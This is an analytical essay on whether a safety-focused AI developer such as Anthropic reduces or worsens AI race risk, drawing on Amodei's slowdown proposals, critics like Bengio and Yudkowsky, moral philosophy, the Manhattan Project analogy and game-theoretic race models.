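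A longer lead would therefore allow more caution, so Amodei can consistently call for both a slowdown and tighter restrictions on China in the same essay. He asked the US government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. China's government was hostile to the plan, as the title of Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) indicates.

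Bauschard agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but he asks what the lead would consist of. One country could have the best model while the other has more AI in its factories, and neither advantage turns directly into military power. He also thinks Amodei is inconsistent, because Amodei says in one part of the essay that AI systems might escape human control but treats them as obedient tools of the state in the part about China. A large American lead would give safety researchers more time, but it might also make war more likely by frightening Beijing into acting against Taiwan or American AI companies before the advantage became permanent.

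Anthropic also cannot use the American lead over China for safety by itself. It might be a year ahead of the best Chinese developer but only a few weeks ahead of OpenAI, so if it stopped for six months, OpenAI would take its place. For the United States to give up much of its lead for safety, all the leading American developers would have to slow down together, and Amodei thinks they need the government's help to do that.

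### What a six-month lead buys

Suppose a careful developer could finish a dangerously capable model on 1 January, and its nearest rival could finish a similar one on 1 July. The careful developer can spend up to six months testing and repairing its model without finishing later than the rival. It can put more people on the work, but if the work takes longer than six months, the rival could finish first.

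A rival can shorten the lead without improving its own research. If the careful developer sells access to an earlier model, the rival can train its own model on that model's answers, a technique called distillation. Say this saves the rival two months. It will now finish on 1 May, which leaves the careful developer four months for safety work, or three if it keeps a month in reserve because it can only guess at the rival's schedule. Anthropic regards distillation as a serious problem. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic complained that Chinese competitors were using it without permission to close the gap rapidly.

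A careful developer loses its lead immediately if someone steals its finished model and gives it to the rival. Suppose the developer has a six-month lead, and there is a 10% chance of theft at the end of each month it holds the model before release. The developer is sure of the first month, has a 90% chance of getting the second, an 81% chance of getting the third, and so on. On average, the lead lasts 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 months. The figures are invented, but they show why a developer that plans to pause while holding a powerful model needs very good security.

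A developer can also use a lead only once. On 1 July the two developers are level, and the careful one starts its next model with no lead. One lead is enough if there is only one dangerous step and six months was long enough to get past it. If each new generation needs more safety work than the last, the developer has to build a new lead every time, which means going faster than its rivals whenever it isn't pausing.

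### A lead of months and a problem of years

Amodei wrote in November that the right choices could make the risks "very small". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues that the American lead over China is far too short for this. He thinks it would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align AI much more capable than people, even with AI helping them. He concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. He reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown would be enough, though he admits that Amodei never quite says so.

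Lifland's group also estimated how much delay particular measures would cause. Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much stronger model to help build the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Anthropic has also delayed a pretraining run, the long first stage of training, by six weeks.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
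|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The six-week postponement does much less, delaying dangerous capabilities by only two or three days in the group's model. Lifland suspects this estimate is slightly too low. Most progress continues during the postponement because Anthropic carries on with its other research. All these figures are medians from very wide ranges, and those for the longer waiting period assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. But the figures would have to be too low by a large factor to overcome Lifland's objection, since a five-month delay would provide only a twelfth of the time needed if safety took five years.

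Lifland would take Amodei's steps in the reverse order. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. Like Amodei, he would have them keep a lead and use it to go more slowly, but as a fallback.

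In the November essay, Amodei replies to the general worry about China. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China, that it must weigh the danger of falling behind against the need for safety, and that it is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Bauschard offers some support for the claim that the United States is ahead, citing estimates that it has more than ten times as many data centres as China, although definitions vary and a count is a poor guide to their size. Amodei still wants talks with Beijing and praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

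None of this increases the extra time from months to years. In his December post, Amodei described how that might happen without a treaty. Democracies would hold China back with export controls and better security, while China limited its own AI because the technology threatened the Communist Party's hold on power, AsiaOne reports. He considers this more realistic than a global pause. But it depends on Chinese leaders coming to fear AI for that reason, and so far they have tended to denounce his proposals rather than adopt them.

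The restrictions may also make a deal harder to reach. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should use the threat of throttling China's progress to get a slowdown that binds both countries. Export controls would then be something to bargain with, whereas Amodei wants to keep them in place during any talks.

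Part of the disagreement may be about the goal. Amodei expects an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly. Cutting a 20% risk to 5% would fit that description, but few people would call 5% very small. If the best Chinese systems trail by the six months to a year that Epoch AI estimates for open-weight models, the United States would also need a longer lead or some restraint from China to slow down for two years, or perhaps even one.

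The argument about time depends on how hard the problem is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks Anthropic looks very good to someone who believes that AI safety is difficult but solvable with Anthropic's methods, and mainly needs competent people who care. Someone who thinks the problem is much harder than that will find the outlook grim whichever company leads.

### What would have to be true

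For the view to hold, a careful developer at the front must meet most of these conditions:

- Its presence does not bring dangerous AI much closer. Rivals' spending and release dates should show no jump after its own big releases.
- It makes safety discoveries that outsiders with good access to other companies' models could not have made.
- It keeps its costly commitments when they become costly. There should be cases in which it lost revenue or time by keeping one, and few in which it weakened one under pressure.
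- Rivals adopt its practices after it does, would not have adopted them anyway, and still follow them a few years later.
- It has a lead, and has used some of it. It should be able to name a model that it finished and held back, say for how long, and show that nobody caught up in the meantime by copying or theft.
- The time it gains goes into solving safety problems. It could publish a list of unsolved problems before a pause and let outsiders check afterwards how many it had solved.
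- The time that safety requires is no longer than the lead plus whatever other companies and countries agree to add. Nobody can measure this in advance, but forecasts from people with no stake in the company would be better evidence than its own.
- It would stop if the evidence turned against it. It should say beforehand which findings would count, and let someone else decide whether they have appeared.

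## The view that a careful developer adds to the race

Critics of Anthropic's founding argument think a careful developer is mainly one more competitor. They rarely accuse the company of faking its concern, but they think good intentions do very little to make the technology less dangerous, and that a respected company with a popular product makes it harder for anyone to stop building it. On this view, staff at such a company should leave, and its founders should have done something else.

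### No developer is careful enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this view furthest. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has warned about advanced AI for about twenty years. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. In an online supplement, *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, they write that no team using anything like modern methods could build superintelligence without causing a catastrophe, which would mean that it hardly matters who builds it.

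They also reject the hope that reckless companies will be too incompetent to be a threat. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years. Boeing's managers knew about and played down a flaw in the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies are still among the largest in their industries. These examples show that a company can survive cutting corners, but they don't show that companies that cut corners usually beat careful rivals.

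Yudkowsky and Soares call the more cautious AI companies "still reckless" and think Anthropic looks good only because observers are "grading on a curve". They point out that Amodei puts the chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe at 10–25%, yet compared AI to cars and airplanes when he testified to Congress. They argue that a company that felt forced to race should be begging world leaders to end the race. Amodei has since moved some way towards this by calling for a slowdown, and he has spoken at the UN Security Council.

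Some current and former Anthropic employees accept much of the criticism. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team there. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and says the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also believes Anthropic is trying its best. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026, two months before he would have received his first shares, told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work was sincere. He complained that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

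Whether it is good to found a careful developer can depend on how dangerous that developer would be. Suppose, using invented figures, that without a careful developer governments have a 10% chance of stopping everyone, and that if they fail, a careless developer builds superintelligence. Suppose also that a careful developer would always finish first, but that its reassuring presence would halve the chance of a government halt to 5%.

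| How hard safety is | Risk if a careless developer builds it | Risk if a careful one does | Total risk without the careful developer | Total risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 99% | 95% | 89.1% | 90.3% |
| Manageable | 20% | 5% | 18.0% | 4.8% |

In the first row, the careful developer wins the race but still makes things slightly worse, because a halt was the only good hope. In the second row, the developer reduces the chance of a halt by the same amount, but this harm is trivial compared with the benefit. Two people could therefore agree completely about Anthropic's effect on politics and still disagree about whether it should exist.

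### Bengio's appeal to researchers

Bengio doesn't think the problem is hopeless. In a letter of October 2026, he asks researchers at frontier companies to consider whether they are deceiving themselves, as he says he once did. For years he told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time, because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He could no longer believe this once ChatGPT was released in 2022.

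Bengio admits there are real reasons to stay, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks the companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough, and that they sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and so focused on trying to make their own work as safe as possible. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered that September, he similarly complained that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks, offer no convincing technical solution, and reply that they are locked in a race.

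Bengio's alternative is LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. Bengio is recruiting for LawZero as well as giving warnings, so he has a stake in the answer, though that is no reason to dismiss him. Like Anthropic's plan, LawZero's depends on well-meaning people building better AI than careless people would. But LawZero has no shareholders and is trying a different design, in which researchers first build an honest predictor and then turn it into a capable agent. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, an interview by Rob Wiblin, mentions the critics' reply that frontier models are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that LawZero's design may arrive too late to matter.

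### How safety work can make the race worse

Bengio's remark about shipping is part of a more general criticism that safety research inside a company mainly makes its products acceptable. This is partly true of the techniques, because a model that follows instructions and doesn't insult customers is both safer and easier to sell. A researcher who improves it has also helped the company raise money for the next model.

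A reputation for safety also attracts staff. After Jan Leike, the head of a safety team at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic, Fortune (2024) called Anthropic the main beneficiary of researchers' worries about reckless employers. It suggested that engineers might avoid such employers for fear of sharing the blame for harmful AI. Amodei hopes this recruitment pressure will improve the industry. But it may also lead people who might have stayed out of AI development, or worked to restrain it, to build AI at the company they find least objectionable.

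Oliver Habryka, who ran a shared office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, described Anthropic's plan as being "the good guys" and having a seat at the table when AI gets dangerous. He thought this relied entirely on trusting the company's leaders, and without that trust he saw Anthropic as only another player in an arms race.

Cruder critics say the companies invented the danger to sell their products or to get regulators to ban smaller competitors. Alexander (2026) answers them well in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. He adds that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. But this shows only that the fear is sincere, and a sincere person can still lend respectability to a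 dangerous project, probably more effectively than a cynic can.

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) makes the less familiar argument that safety research can help careless developers pull ahead. When researchers show that models need another safeguard and no law requires it, only careful developers adopt it, which slows them down. The careless developers' better models then attract more investment and help to build still better ones, so the gap widens until the careful developers hardly matter. The paper proposes spending more on lobbying so that every developer has to adopt the safeguards.

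This argument conflicts with the charge that safety work speeds up a company's products, but both could be right about different kinds of work. Training that makes a model more reliable helps a developer sell it, while a long test before release holds the developer back. The argument includes the caveat that it could fail if careless developers adopt some of the research too, tests become cheap, or business customers prefer the safer supplier, but it includes no measurements of any of these.

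### Does "someone worse would do it" justify doing it?

Suppose Anthropic's founders are right that someone worse would build the technology if they refused. Whether that makes it right for them to build it is a moral question that philosophers were debating long before AI companies existed.

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams invented a case that fits closely, which the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* retells. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older chemist isn't keen on it either, but replies that the job won't disappear if George refuses. In Williams's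 original version, it will go to a man without those scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

Anyone who judges actions purely by their results seems bound to tell George to accept, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Williams thinks this is the wrong answer. By this reasoning, George is as responsible for what another chemist does after his refusal as for what he does himself. George would also have to drop a conviction on which he has built his life whenever other people's plans changed which choice had the best results, and Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity.

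But Williams didn't think refusal was always right. In another case, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free the rest if a visitor called Jim will shoot one himself. Williams thinks Jim probably should. He gives no rule for distinguishing the two cases, but suggests it may matter whether the people in danger are present or hypothetical.

Jim knows what will happen if he refuses, and the person he shoots would have died anyway. A founder of a careful AI company might claim to be in the same position, with far more lives at stake, but the founder can only guess at what would happen without the company, and might cause a catastrophe that nobody else would have caused.

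Jonathan Glover is more sympathetic to judging by results. His 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, which appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), also features a scientist who considers working on chemical and biological weapons. Glover begins with the obvious problem that the excuse would defend almost anything, since someone will always take a job as a hired killer or a police torturer.

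The usual reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover finds this less helpful than it looks, because the answer depends on how one describes the act. The result would be terrible if every biologist worked on weapons, but if every biologist took such a job only when someone equally qualified would otherwise take it, there would be just as many weapons as before. Relying on the simpler question anyway may be disastrous. A country in a nuclear stand-off might disarm because the world would be better if all countries did, and then be destroyed because it was the only one that did.

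Glover prefers to look for consequences that the excuse leaves out. A scientist who refuses the job could look for useful research elsewhere, which the person who takes it instead might never have done. Accepting makes the work look more respectable to colleagues, whereas refusing on principle discredits it a little and lets the scientist campaign against it without seeming a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job intending to do it slowly will have to deceive people every day, and may start to deceive people outside work as well.

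These effects won't always decide whether someone should refuse. Glover contrasts an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, whose refusal nobody would notice, with someone as famous as Bertrand Russell. By that standard, a well-known safety researcher has more reason to refuse than a junior engineer.

The excuse that the work would go ahead anyway is weaker still for people who are hard to replace. A researcher who is easy to replace can truthfully make it, but has little influence on how the work is done. One of the few people who can do the job has real influence, but would also delay the work by refusing. If the founders of a frontier developer say its safety depends on them, they can hardly also say it would have moved just as fast without them.

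### When everyone thinks they are the safer pair of hands

Glover's scientist is deciding about one job, but the same reasoning has different effects when many people use it. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence and worried early about its safety. OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than Google, which by then owned DeepMind, to build advanced AI first, and Anthropic's founders wanted to be more careful than OpenAI. Each new group could truthfully say that someone was already building the technology, partly because an earlier group had reasoned the same way.

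Even well-informed people can misjudge their own effect. Suppose founding a careful developer would make the world slightly more dangerous, and twenty groups consider doing it. If each group independently has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it would make the world safer, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The group that acts is likely to be the one most confident in its own care, so it should give weight to how many similar people saw the same evidence and declined.

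If careful developers all reason alike, perhaps each should follow the rule they would want all of them to follow, and stay out of the race. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, rejects this argument because some companies say they will go ahead whatever anyone else does, so a rule that careful people adopt among themselves won't stop them. That is a good reply to the claim that restraint would end the race, but a weaker one to the claim that restraint would slow it, since three of the leading developers began with people who worried about safety. If those people had all stayed out, the delay would have depended on how far behind the other developers would have been.

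Benton says that many safety staff he knows feel trapped because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton left to join METR.

The physicist Leo Szilard noticed a similar habit of thought in Germany in 1933. His friends expected civilised Germans to resist anything really rough, but Szilard was less hopeful because people kept asking what good their opposition would do and concluding that they would only lose their influence.

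### The German bomb that wasn't coming

Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret because he feared what people would do with it. But German scientists were the first to split a heavy atom, and he was afraid that Hitler would get the bomb first. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American programme. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, presents what followed as a warning to people who work on AI.

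The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, took up 0.4% of US economic output in its peak year. In June 1942, six months before the Americans achieved their first chain reaction, Germany decided against a comparable effort. Its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the materials and workers were needed elsewhere. Werner Heisenberg, the German programme's leading scientist, also couldn't guarantee that an explosion wouldn't set fire to the atmosphere.

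Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the project, learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter. He was the only scientist to resign for that reason. Officials threatened him with deportation to stop him from telling his colleagues why he left. A commenter on Belfield's essay points out that the others could have reached the same conclusion from what they already knew. In July 1945, 70 scientists signed Szilard's petition to limit the bomb's use, but the secretary of state kept it from President Truman. Belfield thinks the project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade.

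He adds the example of the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range missiles by 1961. That year, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had four, while the United States had about forty and kept building more. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, later wrote that he and his colleagues had made the world less safe by working obsessively against an illusory threat.

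Two cases don't prove that the races people believe they are in are usually imaginary, and Belfield says he didn't intend them to. He mentions that people have also underestimated their rivals, as when Americans believed the Soviets would need ten years to build a bomb and they needed four. He also thinks the scientists were arguably right to join, given what they knew in 1939. A later article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) states that not all such sprints are mistaken and not all the mistaken ones are dangerous.

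The analogy with the atomic bomb fails most obviously because rival AI developers exist. Anyone can use OpenAI's or DeepSeek's models and see how good they are. It is still unclear how fast a rival would go if nobody were chasing it, and what China's government intends. Winning is also less attractive with AI because the winner, unlike the bomb's owners, might lose control of what it built.

The scientists' behaviour after 1944 carries over best to AI. Most stayed after their reason for joining had disappeared. Belfield agrees with the commenter that stopping such a project is probably harder than not starting it. Once it is under way, people have careers in it and colleagues they admire. For an AI developer, the equivalent of Rotblat's news might be a credible sign that its main rivals would slow down too, or that its own models were too dangerous to continue with.

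### If careful people leave, who remains?

Scott Alexander, who had attacked OpenAI's founding argument in 2015, later defended cooperation with AI companies. He thought that if AI safety advocates tried to shame these companies, as environmentalists do with oil companies, they would mostly hurt the ones capable of shame, which in 2022 meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those three slowed down, he argued, companies such as Facebook would take the lead, and after them China. He asked whether people would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048.

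Alexander made up those dates and admitted that a gap of thirty years might change the answer. Even four years would matter a great deal to someone like Lifland, who thinks safety researchers need many years. Alexander's other reasons don't depend on dates. Companies pay for good safety research and give researchers access to the newest models. Hostility could also turn AI researchers in general against safety, much as Texas oilmen are against environmentalism. And a company on good terms with safety advocates might help them write regulations.

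Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, thinks too many people in AI don't believe in the risks and don't want to slow down. In his view, they would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning the race and of hiring anyone who wanted to work at the frontier.

Carlsmith gives the fullest defence of joining, though he accepts most of the case against it. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic could be the cause. He believes no company has an adequate plan, and that a wiser world would not allow any of them to continue. He thinks the only viable excuse for building superintelligence now is that someone else would build it anyway. He still expects Anthropic to do more good than harm, because a frontier company can do things that outsiders can't, such as study its own models' alarming behaviour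 and publish the results. But he is wary of any case for the company that relies on it making sacrifices that would cripple its business.

Carlsmith also judges the employee separately from the company. He argues that someone who joins a harmful organisation will by default add to the harm, but that a particular job may do enough good to outweigh that. He went to Anthropic to work on how Claude should behave. One reader replied that his essay fully justified not taking the job, and that he could have campaigned for a treaty instead.

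Safety researchers who stay at a developer are useful there only while the company listens to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who gave their account in a letter to its oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that employees had been free to disagree openly and consult outside experts, and that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to do either. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute. They had achieved something before they left. Wang coined the term "pacing", which the employees' July 2026 petition popularized, and Korbak was METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

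Resigning can also have influence. Coxon's resignation message drew more than 115 million views, and lawmakers responded with calls for regulation. It had that effect because he had been an insider at Anthropic, and he can't repeat it now that he has left. His job also complicates the warning that only careless people will remain if careful people leave. He worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, so Anthropic lost a careful person who was also speeding up its work. If a careful person instead leaves a team that tests models for danger, the company may lose a safety check without slowing down.

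## What models of the race say about adding a careful competitor

Supporters and critics of careful developers disagree mainly about how rivals will react to them. Game theorists study this by specifying what each competitor wants and can choose, then working out what each would do if it expected the others to pursue their own interests. These models can't establish how Anthropic has actually affected OpenAI or Google, but to build one, a theorist has to state what a newcomer's effect depends on. In the best-known model, it depends heavily on how much the newcomer would mind losing.

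### Why a narrow lead is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

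Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, Ash with a capability of 0.8 and Birch with 0.6. They know each other's capabilities, and both have an enmity of 0.5. If Ash chooses safety s, Birch has two options:

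- It can let Ash win, which is worth (1 − e) × s to Birch.
- It can cut its own precautions until its score just beats Ash's. Because Birch starts 0.2 behind, its safety must be slightly below s − 0.2, and that is also what winning is worth to it.

Birch gains by undercutting Ash if s − 0.2 is greater than (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s > 0.2 ÷ e. Ash therefore chooses the highest safety that doesn't tempt Birch to undercut, which is the lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula for teams that know each other's capabilities.

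Here the formula gives Ash a safety level of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. Birch gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by losing, and could win only with a safety level just under 0.2, so it gains nothing by undercutting. But Ash can't be more careful without giving Birch a reason to undercut it. If Ash raised its safety to 0.5, Birch could win with a safety level of almost 0.3, which would be worth more to Birch than the 0.25 it would get by losing.

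Ash would like to take more precautions, but Birch is too close and would hate losing too much. Ash's own enmity doesn't appear in the formula.

### Where the newcomer stands, and whether it can bear to lose

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity and mention different levels only as a possible refinement. The case below, in which a third team joins with an enmity of 0.1, therefore goes beyond their model. It applies the undercutting test to each rival separately, and the leader has to satisfy the test for all of them.

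| Newcomer | Winner | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ash | 0.4 | 60% |
| Capability 0.75, enmity 0.5 | Ash | 0.1 | 90% |
| Capability 0.75, enmity 0.1 | Ash | 0.4 | 60% |
| Capability 0.85, enmity 0.5 | Newcomer | 0.1 | 90% |
| Capability 1.1, enmity 0.5 | Newcomer | 0.6 | 40% |

A newcomer at 0.75 reduces Ash's lead from 0.2 to 0.05. If the newcomer has the usual enmity of 0.5, it will undercut Ash unless Ash lowers its safety level to 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1. If the newcomer's enmity is 0.1, it won't undercut Ash unless Ash's safety level exceeds 0.05 ÷ 0.1 = 0.5. Birch still undercuts Ash above 0.4, so Ash's safety level stays at 0.4. A newcomer at 1.1 leads Ash by 0.3 and can keep a safety level of up to 0.6 without being undercut.

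In this model, a newcomer that stays behind the leader can never make the race safer. One with a capability of 0.75 avoids making it more dangerous only if its enmity is 0.125 or less, a quarter of its rivals'. A newcomer that takes the lead makes the race safer only if it is further ahead of Ash than Ash was of Birch, which means a capability above 1.0. With the usual enmity, any newcomer with a capability between 0.6 and 1.0 increases the danger, whether it is behind Ash or ahead of it.

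A newcomer's good intentions matter only if it is behind the leader and they make it willing to let someone else win. If it leads, they make no difference, because a team at 1.1 that loathed its rivals would also choose 0.6. OpenAI's old promise to stop competing and help a careful project that was close to success amounts to an enmity of zero, and a developer that kept such a promise would be harmless anywhere behind the leader. A developer that thinks only it can be trusted with powerful AI has a high enmity towards everyone else, however much it cares about safety. Anthropic argues for working near the frontier, which is where a newcomer does the most damage in this model, unless it has a large lead or really is prepared to lose.

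Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study a pledge by every competitor to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the winner must give away half, teams lose less by coming second. Suppose each team values money given to good causes at 80% of money it keeps. By their formula, an enmity of 0.5 then falls to about 0.28, and Ash's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. That is a bigger improvement than adding the newcomer at 1.1 produces, but it requires all the competitors to sign and to believe that a winner with extraordinary power would still pay.

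### What the model leaves out

Several of Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions affect what their model implies about adding a careful developer. One is that precautions always slow development. Bengio and colleagues similarly say that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. But some safety work also makes a model easier to sell, so a developer has no competitive reason to skimp on it.

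The model also leaves out the spread of safety techniques between teams, which is central to the hope of a race to the top, but this is easy to add. Suppose the newcomer at 0.75, with the usual enmity of 0.5, publishes a method that halves the speed every team loses to precautions. A given lead then allows twice as much safety, so Ash's level rises from 0.1 to 0.2, still below the 0.4 Ash chose before the newcomer arrived. To bring Ash back to 0.4, the method would have to cut the lost speed to a quarter of its original amount. If the newcomer were too far back to threaten anyone, publishing the method that halves the loss would raise Ash's safety from 0.4 to 0.8.

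Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster in the model, which makes a trailing newcomer look safer than it would be in reality. Real developers all release AI systems, and people can misuse a system that isn't the best in the world. The model also contains no careless developers in the ordinary sense. Every team knows exactly how dangerous its AI is and would suffer equally from a disaster. Teams cut precautions because they are afraid of losing, so a careful developer can't help by persuading them that the danger is real.

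There is a little experimental support for the idea that the team that is behind takes the risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 study, linked unsafe choices to falling behind in a short, simplified race. The link came from an exploratory analysis, and unsafe choices put only the player who made them at risk, so the study is weak evidence about companies whose mistakes would harm everyone.

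### When a commitment to caution makes rivals slow down

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how firms divide limited money and staff between speed and safety, whereas Armstrong and colleagues start from how fast each team can go. Speed improves a firm's chance of building artificial general intelligence first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays the firm. The model also assumes that firms place enormous value on being first.

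*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds that more firms make the race faster and more dangerous, because each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. This result assumes that a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, so it fits a newcomer that takes researchers and investors from existing companies better than one that attracts money that would otherwise have been spent outside AI. Gan also finds that the number of developers matters, though in a model where safety effort is fixed.

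A firm expects to gain from building AGI only while the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, it expects building AGI to do it more harm than good, yet it keeps racing. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect the firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". People who join AI companies because someone will build the technology anyway reason in a similar way. In the model, all the firms can reason correctly this way and still end up worse off than if none had started.

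The same threshold determines whether giving each firm more resources raises or lowers the risk of a catastrophe once AGI arrives. More resources always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, they also lower this risk, because a firm that expects to gain from AGI has a reason to spend some of the extra on safety, but they raise it when there are many. Restricting computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only a few developers.

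Some of the paper's results are more encouraging for a careful developer. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. A government project designed to put safety before speed could have a similar effect. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that such measures help "in some environments".

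*Racing to the Precipice* doesn't consider commitments, but its rules show why one might work. Suppose Ash, with a capability of 0.8, commits to complete safety before Birch chooses its safety level. Ash's score is now −0.2, so Birch can win with a safety level of almost 0.8 and has no reason to go lower. The risk falls from 60% to about 20%, even though Ash loses. Ash does no worse, because Birch's fairly safe victory is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to Ash, the same as its own dangerous one. If Ash's enmity were any lower, it would prefer to commit.

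This works much less well if another team is close behind. With a third team at 0.75, Ash's restraint leaves that team racing Birch, with a lead of 0.15 and a safety level of 0.3. The resulting 70% risk is lower than the 90% risk if Ash had kept racing, but far above 20%.

A company's main difficulty is making its promise of restraint credible. If rivals suspect that it will drop its precautions when it falls behind, they have to prepare for it to race. A government laboratory with a fixed budget and no product to sell could make that promise more convincingly than a company that needs customers to pay for its next model. A commercial developer that joins the race but remains free to abandon its precautions is closer to the model's extra firm than to its cautious public project.

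*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead a firm to delay releasing its AI so that it can learn from a rival's experience while the rival bears the risk. But the advantage of going first gives firms a reason to hurry, and the paper finds that this advantage is more likely to cause a race to the bottom when the firms' technologies are similar. A careful developer might therefore do less harm by using a different design from its rivals than by building a similar system more carefully.

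### The saviour's trap

Concern about safety can become a reason to hurry. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the saviour's trap. A developer believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's, so it concludes that it has to deploy first for everyone's sake.

Tan begins with two equally safe competitors who would suffer equally if either one's AI went wrong. The size of the catastrophe has no effect on whether a competitor would rather go first or second, because going second gives no protection. In an invented example, deploying costs $10 billion, a catastrophe would cost each side $100 billion, and each side's AI has a 50% chance of being safe. Going first is better than going second if AGI is worth more than 10 ÷ 0.5 = $20 billion to the winner. But the winner can expect a net gain only if AGI is worth more than (10 + 0.5 × 100) ÷ 0.5 = $120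 billion. Between those two values, each side would rush to deploy an AI that it expected to leave it worse off. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

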